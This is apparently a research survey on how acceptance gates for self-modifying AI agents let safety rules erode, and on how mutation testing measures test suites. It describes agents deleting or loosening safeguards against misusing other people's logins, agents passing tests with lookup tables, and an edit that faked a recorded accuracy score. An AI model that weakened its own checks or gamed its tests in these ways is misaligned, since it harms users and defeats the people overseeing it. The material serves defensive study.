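In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied a loss that barely changes test results, even when the tests cover the right behaviour. Developers often guard against one kind of harm with several overlapping rules, so that if one fails, another still works. Deleting one rule changes almost nothing that a gate can observe while the others still work.

Their main setting was AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which an agent acts for a user. The agent's notes list login details, and in the "trap" tasks one entry is a working login that belongs to someone else. The harness starts with four safeguards:

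- **Owner label:** every note names the person it belongs to.
- **Matching rule:** the agent uses a login from the notes only if it matches the user's own.
- **Account check:** after logging in, the agent confirms that the account is the user's.
- **General warning:** the agent must never act on another person's account.

The researchers measured how often an agent misused a login under each of the 16 combinations of safeguards, and called a combination protected if the rate was at most 5%. They defined margin as the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would leave the agent unprotected. The table gives the margin for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model that ran most of the loops, and misuse rates for that model and the weaker Qwen3-30B.

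| Safeguards left | Margin | Misuse, DeepSeek | Misuse, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Owner label and matching rule | 2 | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Owner label | 1 | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Matching rule | 1 | 0.8% | 60.0% |
| Account check and general warning | 0 | 5.8% | 33.3% |
| General warning | 0 | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| None | 0 | 69.2% | 60.0% |

With DeepSeek, an agent with only the matching rule behaves almost exactly like one with all four safeguards, but deleting that rule would lead to frequent misuse. Testing the agent's current behavior cannot reveal this difference in margin, which depends on how the agent would behave after losing another safeguard.

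Even a gate that checks for harm is unlikely to detect the deletion of a safeguard if another working safeguard remains. In that case, a deletion caused new misuse in 1.6% of trap tasks. A batch of 40 tasks contained about four trap tasks, so it would reveal the deletion about 6% of the time. When the deletion left the agent unprotected, it caused new misuse in 42% of trap tasks, and a batch would reveal it about 89% of the time.

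### Deletions by chance and deletions for gain

The study ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, each round tested whether the gate would accept the deletion of one randomly chosen remaining safeguard. The design borrows from mutation testing, in which testers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them. This approach measures how a gate responds to deletions, not how often real agents propose them.

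Whether a gate accepts a harmless-looking deletion depends on

z = g√n / σ,

where g is the true change in the success rate, n is the number of tasks in a batch, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a single task. The usual rule accepts with a probability of roughly Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a paired test at the 5% level with roughly Φ(z − 1.645).

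If a safeguard doesn't affect task performance, z is near 0 and whether its deletion is accepted depends on noise. In AppWorld, the usual rule accepted 48% of the proposed deletions and the paired test accepted 4%. After eight rounds, five of the six agents under the usual rule were unprotected, and four of those had no safeguards left. None of the six agents under the paired test were unprotected. The gains that led the usual rule to accept these deletions did not carry over to new tasks. So and colleagues call this process drift, a term from population genetics for changes that spread by chance.

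The paired test slows drift but does not stop it, because every round adds another chance of error. In simulations of the AppWorld loops, the agent was unprotected after 200 rounds 79% of the time under the paired test and 12% of the time under a betting test like the one in *PACE*. The tradeoff is that the betting test accepted a useful edit worth 7.5 points only 2% of the time, compared with 10% for the paired test.

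Cautious statistical tests help much less when a safeguard slows the agent down. The second setting, OpsSim, is a simulated operations service where an agent clears out old files and must not delete any that are in use. With a limit of three steps per task, an agent that followed all four safeguards solved 30% of ordinary tasks, while an agent with no safeguards solved all of them. Deleting a safeguard therefore raised the success rate, and the paired test correctly detected the gain. Seven of twelve agents under this test ended up unprotected. In simulations, replacing it with the betting test lowered the risk after 200 rounds only from 84% to 80%.

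### Why larger batches made things worse

To vary how often a safeguard made the agent fail, So and colleagues raised the limit to four steps, at which none of the four safeguards caused failures, and changed how one of them worked. This safeguard told the agent to ask a file's owner before deleting the file, and on some tasks the owner never replied, so the agent failed. The table shows how many of six loops lost protection under the paired test. A dash marks a combination they did not run.

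| Success lost to the safeguard | 20 tasks per batch | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | – | 0 | – |
| 3.3 points | – | 0 | 5 |
| 8.3 points | – | 1 | 5 |
| 15 points | 0 | 6 | – |
| 31.7 points | – | 4 | – |

When the safeguard lowered the pass rate on ordinary tasks by 15 points, all six harnesses kept it with batches of 20 tasks and all six lost it with batches of 40. The significance test explains the difference. The version without the safeguard almost never fails a task that the other version solves, and if it has no such losses, it needs at least five wins (tasks that only it solves) to be significantly better at the 5% level. A batch of 40 has about 36 ordinary tasks, and 15% of those is 5.4 wins on average. A batch of 20 gives about 2.7, which is usually too few.

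A larger batch normally makes a gate more reliable, and here it did so in the narrow sense that the test detected real gains more often. But a safeguard added nothing to the success rate when other safeguards covered for it, so the more accurate test was better at identifying safeguards that were worth deleting by that measure.

The results for 120 tasks are weaker evidence because the pool had only 60 tasks of each kind, so tasks repeated within a batch. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks does not have this flaw.

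The researchers had also predicted the effect of batch size before they ran these loops, which makes their account of it more convincing than one found afterwards. But of the 177 predictions they registered, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 behind their main claims, 7 held. In three of the other 7, the effect was in the expected direction but fell short of a threshold; in two, it was stronger than expected; and in two, a gate that checked for harm protected less than predicted. They also came to the drift explanation only after an early prediction for AppWorld had failed to replicate.

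### The lost margin under a weaker model

Having fewer safeguards does no harm while the remaining ones work, but those may stop working if an operator moves the harness to another model, for example to save money. To test this, So and colleagues ran the final AppWorld harnesses with Qwen3-30B. The table covers six loops for each gate. The "batch check" applies the usual rule and also rejects a candidate if any trap task in the batch shows new misuse. The "large audit" runs 120 trap tasks on each new candidate.

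| Gate | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 5 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Usual rule with batch check | 1 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Usual rule with large audit | 0 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Usual rule with ablation check | 0 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired test | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The large audit kept every agent safe under DeepSeek, but five of its six final harnesses had a margin of only 1. In one loop with the batch check, the gate accepted three deletions in a row without any new misuse. That loop's final harness misused logins in 2.5% of trap tasks under DeepSeek and 57.5% under Qwen3-30B.

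Whether a safeguard is redundant may depend on the model. Either the owner label or the matching rule is enough for DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B depends mainly on the label. Misuse occurred in 2 of 200 runs with harnesses that kept the label and at least one other safeguard, and in 89 of 200 runs with harnesses that lacked the label.

This evidence is narrow. Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose it for this work. Two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed a much smaller effect. Among harnesses still protected under DeepSeek, those from the less strict gates had misuse rates only 2.5 points higher than those from the paired test. In other simulated tasks, strong models avoided the harm even without written rules, so no gate could detect the loss of a rule.

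Agents that rewrite their harness freely loosen safeguards but seldom delete a whole one. In 18 loops where DeepSeek proposed its own edits, one rewrite told the agent to check the account only if it was already unsure who owned the login. With that as the only safeguard, the misuse rate was 63%, compared with 38% for the original wording. Seven of the ten accepted edits to safety text in these loops relaxed a check. On new tasks, the ten edits raised success by an average of 7.5 points each over the version before, so on the whole the gates had again accepted real improvements.

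Changes to text that nobody has labelled as a safeguard can also cause harm. The researchers ran GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, three times. It left the login rules unchanged, but in two runs it rewrote the notes to tell the agent to use the stored login. With DeepSeek, the agent still followed the rules. With Qwen3-30B, the two resulting harnesses misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original. This shows that such harm can occur, but there were too few events to estimate how often.

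### Frozen text and ablation checks

One remedy is to keep the agent's edits from changing the safety text. In four of the free-rewriting loops, the system restored this text after every edit. The final harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, up from 40% at the start and more than under any other gate in these loops. The misuse rate was zero under DeepSeek and 1.9% under Qwen3-30B. In OpsSim with three steps, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops protected and lowered success by 5 points.

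Freezing requires someone to know which text matters, and an agent can still contradict that text elsewhere. One harness gained a tip outside the frozen text that discouraged extra account checks.

The other remedy measures margin directly. For each candidate, the gate removes the remaining safeguards one at a time, runs 30 trap tasks on each reduced version, and accepts the candidate only if every version stays protected. None of the six AppWorld loops with this ablation check lost protection. All six OpsSim loops also stayed protected, but the check kept three of the slow safeguards, and success on ordinary tasks was 35 points lower than under the usual rule. That loss may be acceptable if it prevents serious harm, but this is a judgment for the operator and can't be settled with a significance test.

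With only 30 tasks per check, a version with a true misuse rate of 10% still passes 18% of the time. Four of the six AppWorld harnesses ended with a margin of 1. The check also applies to whole safeguards. In three loops where the agent could rewrite freely, the check let it weaken the wording of the matching rule every time.

### Testing the gate and undoing its mistakes

Removing part of a gate's prompt can also show whether the gate works at all. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, examined a gate on their company's platform in which a language model scored the diversity of training data. The model was instructed to reward a wide range of tasks and penalise sets dominated by a few. It gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs at different levels of imbalance, and again after the researchers deleted every mention of imbalance from the prompt. The gate had never reported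 an error, so its operators had assumed that it worked. The score did not change with imbalance in 9 of 37 configurations, all of which used the smallest of the three judge models tested.

Every gate will sometimes accept a bad edit, so it also matters whether the operator can reverse one. In tests with a simulated airline service agent, restoring a saved copy of the old prompt returned the agent's results to within normal variation. When a model instead wrote a new edit to undo the change, the share of tasks with their original outcome stayed 16 percentage points below what normal variation would explain. While the accepted edits were in use, they changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, and even a perfect rollback does not reverse what the agent has already done for users.

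## Mutation testing as a measure of a test suite

Deleting an instruction from a gate's prompt to see whether the gate's scores change is a simple case of mutation testing, which software testers have used since the 1970s. A tester plants a small fault in a working program and runs the tests. If they all still pass, the suite does not check whatever the fault changed. Repeating this with many faults measures the suite itself before anyone uses it to judge a patch.

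### Planting faults in a correct program

A mutant is a copy of a program with one small planted change. A mutation operator is a rule for making such changes, such as replacing > with <, deleting a statement or swapping one variable for another. A suite detects a mutant if at least one test passes on the original and fails on the mutant. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can detect them. Testers call these equivalent mutants and leave them out of the score when they can identify them:

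mutation score = mutants detected / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

The following function correctly returns the median of three numbers:

```
1  if a > b: swap a and b
2  if b > c: set b to c
3  if a > b: set b to a
4  return b
```

After line 1, *a* is the smaller of the first two numbers and *b* is the larger. Line 2 lowers *b* to *c* if *c* is smaller, and line 3 raises *b* to *a* if *b* is now less than *a*. The table shows what five mutants return on the three tests from the first worked example and on two more tests.

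| Mutant | (1,2,3) | (2,3,1) | (5,5,5) | Added: (3,2,1) | Added: (1,3,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 2: replace > with < | 3, wrong | 3, wrong | 5 | 3, wrong | 3, wrong |
| Line 3: delete | 2 | 1, wrong | 5 | 1, wrong | 2 |
| Line 1: delete | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3, wrong | 2 |
| Line 2: compare *a* with *c*, not *b* with *c* | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3, wrong |
| Line 1: replace > with ≥ | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

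The last mutant is equivalent, because it differs from the original only in swapping two equal numbers. The three original tests detect two of the other four, for a score of 50%. They miss the deletion of line 1 because none of them has the largest number first. A fourth test, (3,2,1), detects that deletion and raises the score to 75%. The four tests make every condition true at least once and false at least once, but they still miss a mutant that is wrong on 240 of the 729 triples of whole numbers from 1 to 9. A fifth test, (1,3,2), where the third number is the median, detects it and raises the score to 100%.

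### Two assumptions about programmers

Mutants contain small errors, while real faults can be large. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) addresses this difference with the coupling effect, the claim that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones. Mutation testing also assumes the competent programmer hypothesis. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) states it as the assumption that a programmer who understands the task writes a program that is correct or close to correct.

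Let P be the program and Φ the set of all programs close to it. Suppose P passes every test, and every program in Φ that behaves differently from P fails at least one. If Φ contains a correct program, that program passes every test, so it must behave the same as P, and P is correct. In practice Φ is far too large to run, so testers run a small set of simple mutants and rely on the coupling effect to cover the rest.

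Budd and colleagues proved that the simple mutants are enough for two restricted kinds of program, decision tables and a small subset of LISP. For Fortran, they ran an experiment in which an expert who already knew the 25 errors in 11 programs tried to write tests that would detect every mutant but miss the error. The expert managed this for only 5 of the 25. Tests that exercise every branch would have been certain to expose 8 of the 25. Three of the five errors the expert hid were omissions, such as a missing clause in a condition, and mutation operators can only alter existing code.

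### Mutants and real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested the coupling effect on 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they built one or more pairs of suites from the developers' tests, differing only by the test that exposed the bug. They generated about 230,000 mutants of the fixed code. For 73% of the bugs, the test that exposed the bug also detected at least one mutant that the suite without it missed.

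Of the remaining 95 bugs, Just and colleagues thought that stronger or new operators could help with 32. They saw no suitable operator for the other 63. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong, and in 7 the program contained code, often for a special case, that should not have been there.

The study also compared 35,141 automatically generated suites. Suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to expose the real bug, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. But the study did not control for suite size, and larger suites detect more mutants and more bugs simply because they contain more tests.

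Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, did control for suite size, using 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs from C programs. They drew thousands of random suites from large pools of tests. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and bug detection lay between 0.35 and 0.75, but the correlations fell to about 0.05–0.20 when all the suites had the same size.

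Yet compared with random suites of the same size, suites in the top 10% by mutation score had a significantly better chance of detection for 138 of the Java bugs, by 11 percentage points on average, and for 59 of the C bugs, by 46 points. The correlations may be weak partly because random suites of equal size from one pool have similar scores, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Noise may also weaken them. Papadakis and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bug, so most of the score comes from mutants unrelated to it.

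A developer who writes tests for undetected mutants can therefore expect to find more faults on average, but a difference of a few points in mutation score between two suites of similar size is weak evidence that one is better. Suite size cannot explain the differences in mutation score in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), because the runs it compares differ only in where a test's expected value comes from.

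*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a replication with suites written by language models, found a similar split. Among suites of the same size from the same model, mutation score correlated weakly with real-bug detection. Across models the correlation was much stronger, about 0.70 for suites of three or five tests when the researchers averaged each model's results, although a normalised version of the score had no significant correlation. Mutation scores may therefore be a fair way to choose which model should write tests, but a poor way to choose between two suites from the same model.

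### Comparison with code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Measuring it takes much less computation than measuring a mutation score because it needs only one run of the suite. But a test can execute a line without checking its result. A suite that called the median function on a thousand inputs and ignored the answers would cover every line and detect none of the mutants in the table. Mutation testing measures the oracles as well as the inputs, so it would have exposed the weakness of the libtiff test scripts in GenProg's benchmark, most of which checked only the exit code.

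In the study by Just and colleagues, adding the test that exposed a bug raised the mutation score in 75% of the pairs of suites, but raised statement coverage in only 46%. Where coverage did not change, the mutation score still rose in 59% of pairs, though the rise was small. The extra test in those pairs detected an average of two new mutants, and 40% of such tests detected none.

Coverage is least informative when it is nearly complete, as it often is for tests written by language models. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports line coverage close to 100% for suites whose mutation scores varied widely, with a correlation of only 0.11 between coverage and mutation score. Suites with more test functions tended to have lower mutation scores (r = −0.31), so a higher number of tests did not indicate higher quality either.

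This extra information takes a lot of machine time and human effort to collect. If a suite takes ten minutes to run, testing a thousand mutants takes about a week of machine time, although testers can shorten this by running only the tests that reach the changed code. Someone also has to review the mutants that the suite doesn't detect. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* measured the effort spent on mutants that lead to no useful test and concluded that trying to detect every mutant is neither practical nor desirable.

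### Mutants and tests from language models

Meta, the company that owns Facebook and WhatsApp, avoids much of this cost by generating few mutants and aiming them at one concern. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system called ACH that makes three requests to the model Llama 3.1 70B:

1. **Make a fault.** The model receives a class, its existing tests and a past privacy bug, and writes a version of the class with a similar bug. ACH keeps the mutant only if it compiles and passes the existing tests.
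2. **Check for equivalence.** The model judges whether the mutant behaves exactly like the original.
3. **Write a test.** The model writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant. ACH runs the test on both to confirm this.

ACH processed 10,795 classes and produced 9,095 mutants that passed the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of them as not equivalent to the original code and generated 571 new tests. Engineers reviewed 191 tests and accepted 73%, although they considered only 36% relevant to privacy. Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that kept only tests that add coverage would have discarded them. An older Meta tool that aims for coverage wrote tests for six times as many classes, but those tests detected only 2.4% of the mutants, compared with 15% for ACH's tests.

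No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, and typically 10% to 15% of the mutants that rule-based tools produce are equivalent. For ACH, the proportion was 36% in a hand-checked sample of 381. Many of the equivalent mutants were easy to recognise, because the model had only added a comment announcing a bug and left the code unchanged. The model's own equivalence check found 47% of them. When a simple program first stripped the added comments and removed identical copies, the combined check found 96%, and 95% of the mutants it rejected were equivalent. The remaining errors don't add to engineers' work, because engineers review only tests that have already detected a mutant.

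ACH generates tests that pass on the current code, so if that code has a fault, a new test may require the faulty behaviour. An acceptance gate that uses such tests could wrongly reject edits that correct the agent's behaviour.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta system that starts from the proposed code change. A model infers what the change is for and lists how it might go wrong. The system turns each risk into a mutant of the old code, writes a test to detect that mutant, and runs the test on the new code. It found at least one test that passed before the change and failed after it for 7.9% of changes, compared with 4.0% when the change itself was treated as a mutant without considering its purpose.

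A failure of this kind shows only that behaviour changed, which may be what the programmer wanted. Becker and colleagues asked engineers about 41 such failures, and the engineers confirmed eight as bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. A self-modifying agent produces the same kind of change, but a gate can't rely on the agent's own word that it intended the new behaviour, so the gate needs another source of intent.

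Test-writing systems now use undetected mutants as feedback. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of 89.5% and 89.1% on two sets of short Java programs. In *Test vs Mutant* (2026), one agent writes tests while another tries to write mutants that those tests miss. A single model doing both jobs may overlook the same faults in each, so *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) uses rule-based mutants to keep the planted faults independent of the models under test.

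Mutation can also supply a training reward. In an example from *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), an adversary makes eight faulty variants of the agent's own patch. A test that checks only that the reported input no longer causes an error detects at most one variant, so it receives almost no reward.

Any such score can itself become a target. A test that compares the source file with a stored copy would detect every mutant without running the program. Equivalent mutants are a useful control because a test that fails on one is checking something other than behaviour.

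### When the program comes from a search

The competent programmer hypothesis describes someone who understands the task and tries to do it. A search against tests selects programs only by whether they pass, so it can discard a program that is almost right and keep one that is far from right. Budd and colleagues allowed for this exception. They held that a program that passed their test was either correct or "pathological", which they defined as a program that no competent programmer would have written.

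In the median example, the five tests in the table have a perfect mutation score for these mutants, but they reject only one of the two overfitting patches from the first worked example. They reject the patch with the extra comparison because it returns 3 instead of 2 on (1,3,2). The patch with the constant 2 passes all five tests, although it is usually wrong. None of the mutation operators used here would have produced that constant.

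Replacing the 2s in the tests with other medians would catch this patch, but no choice of tests would solve the general problem. An agent that can read a test suite T can always pass it with a lookup table that stores the expected outputs and returns 0 on every other input. The mutation score of T depends only on the correct program and the chosen mutants, so it can be 100% even though the table passes T. Including the table among the mutants would keep the score below 100%, because T can't detect its own table, and any larger suite would have a larger table that passes it.

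The expert in the 1980 experiment was also an adversary, but a much weaker one than an optimising agent. The expert chose tests to hide a fixed error, while an optimising agent chooses the program after seeing the tests. The agent that stored a C compiler's answers in a table did this, and no series of small mistakes turns a working compiler into that table. Just and colleagues could find no mutation operator for seven bugs because the program contained unwanted extra code. Those bugs are perhaps the closest thing in their data to a special case fitted to a test.

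The assumption becomes less reasonable with each additional attempt that a gate selects by visible score. A language model learns from human code, so its first attempt at a fix may well be nearly correct, like the patch that skipped SymPy's coordinate check in one mode.

Kiele and Saad (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, showed a language model code and its tests, and asked for mutants that the tests would miss. On two collections of short Python problems, 87.7% and 79.1% of the mutants passed all the basic tests but failed a larger suite. These results show that a model that can read the tests can easily write wrong programs that pass them. They don't estimate how often agents overfit, because the model was asked for wrong programs.

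### What mutation still finds

If a mutant behaves differently from the original program but passes every test, the tests don't check the behaviour that changed. That gap exists no matter who writes the next version of the program. Mutation testing is especially useful against patches that only remove functionality, as most of GenProg's did. Statement deletion is a standard mutation operator, so applying it before the repair would probably have revealed many of the features that a patch could remove without failing a test.

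Such gaps are common in the code that agents edit. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tested 1,962 mutants of code that agents had patched in 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Existing tests in the files the agents had touched detected 45.6% of the mutants. The agents' own tests detected another 4.1% that no other suite in the comparison did. Some of the undetected mutants may be equivalent to the original code, but a gate that used only those existing tests could miss around half of the small faults in the code being changed.

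A mutation score can give a guarantee if the agent may make only a few kinds of edit. Suppose the current version is correct and the agent can change it only by deleting one statement or reversing one comparison. The mutants then include every possible edit, and a score of 100% means that no harmful edit can pass the tests. This guarantee covers only one edit from that version. Extending it to a series of edits again requires the coupling effect, and the safeguard-deletion loops showed how a series of apparently harmless deletions can leave an agent unprotected.

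Testers can also write mutants that resemble known exploits. For the median function, one such mutant is a table of the visible tests' answers. The visible tests cannot detect it, but a single new triple drawn at random from the 729 exposes it more than 99% of the time. A suite that scores low on such mutants therefore needs tests that the agent has not seen, and adding more visible ones would not help. Benchmarks that measure ordinary testing skill exclude these mutants. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), for example, forbids mutants that detect the test's name or copy its inputs, which is sensible for imitating programmers' mistakes. By contrast, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) takes exploits that earned a reward, uses them to repair the verifier, and then checks that legitimate solutions still pass.

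The program being mutated can be an agent. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines operators that each alter one component of an agent (its prompt, tools, model or context). *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) uses mutants with a named fault, such as an agent that skips the authentication check or answers a data question without querying the database. It counts a mutant only if a probe confirms that the mutant misbehaves. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) creates mutants by deleting a clause from an airline agent's policy or keeping only the first 40% of it.

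Agents vary between runs, so detecting their mutants takes many more runs. If a planted fault lowers an agent's success rate from 70% to 60%, a tester needs about 280 independent runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% level. The verdict also depends on the grader. A programmed check and a model acting as judge gave the same verdict on only 75% of 488 airline conversations.

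### Mutating the gate

An acceptance gate is also a program, so testers can plant faults in it. Useful mutants of a test runner include one that ignores crashes, one that skips a file of tests and one that always records a perfect score. GenProg's patches exploited a real fault of the first kind in the PHP test harness, and the last mutant resembles the edit that set an agent's recorded accuracy to 1.0. Running the gate on a correct program cannot detect a runner that always reports success, because a correct program passes either way. The gate's own tests must therefore include candidates known to be bad, and they must be run from outside the code that the agent can edit.

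*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of experiment, which reveal different failures in a checker. Most earlier work plants faults in the material a checker reads, to find out what it can detect. The alternative is to alter the statements that make the checker reject something, then run the checker's own tests. If the tests still pass, the checker could lose that rejection without anyone noticing.

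*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) is an example of the first kind. It planted faults in the tools of a small test domain. In 229 cases the fault changed a tool's behaviour, and the checker missed 225 of these. In 119 of the missed cases, no rule covered the changed behaviour. In another 86, a rule existed but the checker never put the tool into a state that would reveal the fault, and in the remaining 20 the checker crashed.

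Even a perfect score on mutants of the gate covers only the faults that someone has thought of. In *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026), successive versions of an evaluation harness passed all of their own checks (15, 41 and 62) while containing nine defects between them. The researchers later rebuilt these defects as 16 mutants, and the current checks reject all of them. But three passed until the researchers added checks for them, so they treat the result as evidence that the old defects won't return, not as a measure of how well the checks detect new ones. The researchers also planted three reworded hints that gave away answers, and each passed all 64 checks. They conclude that lists of forbidden words cannot rule out such leaks and that finding them takes independent adversarial review.

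## Trials of stronger tests and patch filters

A low mutation score shows that a test suite has gaps, and the obvious remedy is to add tests. Each new test needs an input and an expected output. Tools can easily generate inputs, but they have no direct way to determine the correct output. Whether a remedy worked depended in large part on where its expected outputs came from.

### Tests generated from faulty code

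In *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017) tried generated tests on 224 bugs from four Java projects in Defects4J, a standard collection of real bugs. They used EvoSuite, which runs the current program on new inputs and records whatever it returns as the expected output. This works well for catching accidental changes to a correct program, but in repair the current program is faulty, so the recorded output can be wrong. Their example is an addition function that subtracts when the first number is 10. For the input (5, 5), EvoSuite would write a test that correctly expects 10. For (10, 8), it would write a test that expects 2, which a correct patch would fail.

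Generated tests can catch a patch that overfits by breaking behaviour that used to be right, because the outputs recorded from the unpatched program are correct for those inputs. If a patch overfits by leaving part of the bug in place, the recorded outputs for the affected inputs are wrong, so the tests favour keeping the bug.

Because the tools could not identify incorrect tests, the researchers did not require patches to pass every generated test. For jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, they collected every plausible patch found in two hours and chose the one that failed the fewest generated tests. For Nopol, they added the generated tests one at a time and dropped any test that left Nopol unable to find a patch within twice its original time.

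Nopol had plausible patches for 42 bugs, 3 of them correct. The generated tests changed its patch for 34 of the 42 bugs in at least one run. Nopol kept its three correct patches, but only one wrong patch became correct. That patch was for a bug in which a check meant for numbers above zero also applied to zero. Nopol's original patch allowed the check to run only on negative numbers, so the check never applied. With the generated tests, Nopol allowed it to run on any number except zero, which is equivalent to the developers' fix.

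The results for jGenProg were worse. It produced plausible patches for 27 bugs, but only 5 bugs had correct ones, and the generated tests did not lead to a correct patch for any of the other 22. The method was run 30 times on each of the 5 bugs and returned a correct patch in only 91 of the 150 runs. In some of the other runs, it chose a wrong patch because that patch changed less of the faulty behaviour that the tests had recorded.

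The extra tests also slowed Nopol down. It often needed about a minute per bug without them. With them, it averaged an hour or less for 28 of the 42 bugs, but more than ten hours for three, including one that took 24 hours.

Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, measured two kinds of overfitting separately, damage to working behaviour and incomplete fixes. The generated tests reduced the damage for 16 of 19 bugs. But incomplete fixes improved in only two cases and got worse in two others, according to Wu and colleagues' November 2026 audit of research on patch correctness.

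The audit also covers RGT, which generates tests in much the same way but takes the expected outputs from the developers' fix. RGT caught 274 of 381 patches (72%) that earlier researchers had labelled wrong. It also flagged 16 of 257 patches labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of these had been mislabelled and six were false alarms. Generated inputs can therefore expose most wrong patches if the expected outputs come from a reliable source.

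Language models often write tests that match what the code does, even when names, comments and documentation might show what it was meant to do. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study of short functions in which tests that models wrote from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise. The paper adds that developers usually judge test generators by whether the tests pass and cover the changed code. A test that expects the faulty output meets both criteria.

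### Adversarial tests for a benchmark

SWE-bench has a developers' fix for every task, which avoids much of this difficulty. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used these fixes to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages:

1. **Cover the changed code.** A language model reads the issue, the fix and the developers' tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any test that depends on incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message. The system traces which nearby lines affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes tests for those that no test has reached.
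2. **Attack the new tests.** The model writes mutants of the fix that contain a subtle error but pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant behaves differently from the fix. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, the model writes a test to reject it. If a mutant that behaves the same fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

One task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They fail a new test that uses a number as the password. Users whose passwords are always text would never notice this fault, so a rejected patch may still be useful.

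The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the agent to fifth place. The method strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks, compared with 2% for an earlier system. It strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Pro, where agents score much lower, so a harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests.

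The 19.8% figure depends on the new tests being fair. The researchers inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with new tests tied to details of the developers' fix, the same fault that OpenAI found in some of the benchmark's original tests. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. Otherwise, the method would probably have appeared to catch more bad patches while rejecting more good ones.

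Tests that distinguish a bug from its fix can still misclassify other patches. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark of 619 tasks with about 83,000 candidate patches. The best configuration produced tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix for 59% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct candidate and rejected every wrong one for only 9% of tasks. The 9% figure depends on the number of candidates and on labels that come from each benchmark's own tests.

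A developer could use SWE-ABS to strengthen the benchmark that scores a self-modifying agent. But it cannot judge a new edit to the agent's own code in the same way, because nobody has yet written the correct version of that edit.

### Relations instead of answers

Some tests need no expected output. A property is a statement that must hold for every valid input, and a property-based test checks it on many generated inputs. Writing one requires a property worth checking, a generator of valid inputs, and an oracle that can check the property, according to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026). A metamorphic test changes an existing input in a known way and checks how the output changes (*Exploring and Lifting the Robustness of LLM-powered Automated Program Repair*, 2024).

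These tests can expose overfitting patches to the median function without anyone having to work out a median. Changing the order of the three numbers should not change their median, and adding 10 to each number should raise it by 10. Reordering exposes the overfitting patch with the extra comparison, which returns 2 on (1,2,3) but 1 on (2,1,3). Adding 10 exposes the patch with the constant 2, which returns 2 on both (1,2,3) and (11,12,13).

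But a function that returns the average of the three numbers satisfies both relations and passes the three original tests. A stronger property, which only the median satisfies, is that at least two of the inputs are no larger than the output and at least two are no smaller. Checking this property on ten random triples of whole numbers from 1 to 9 would expose either overfitting patch more than 99% of the time.

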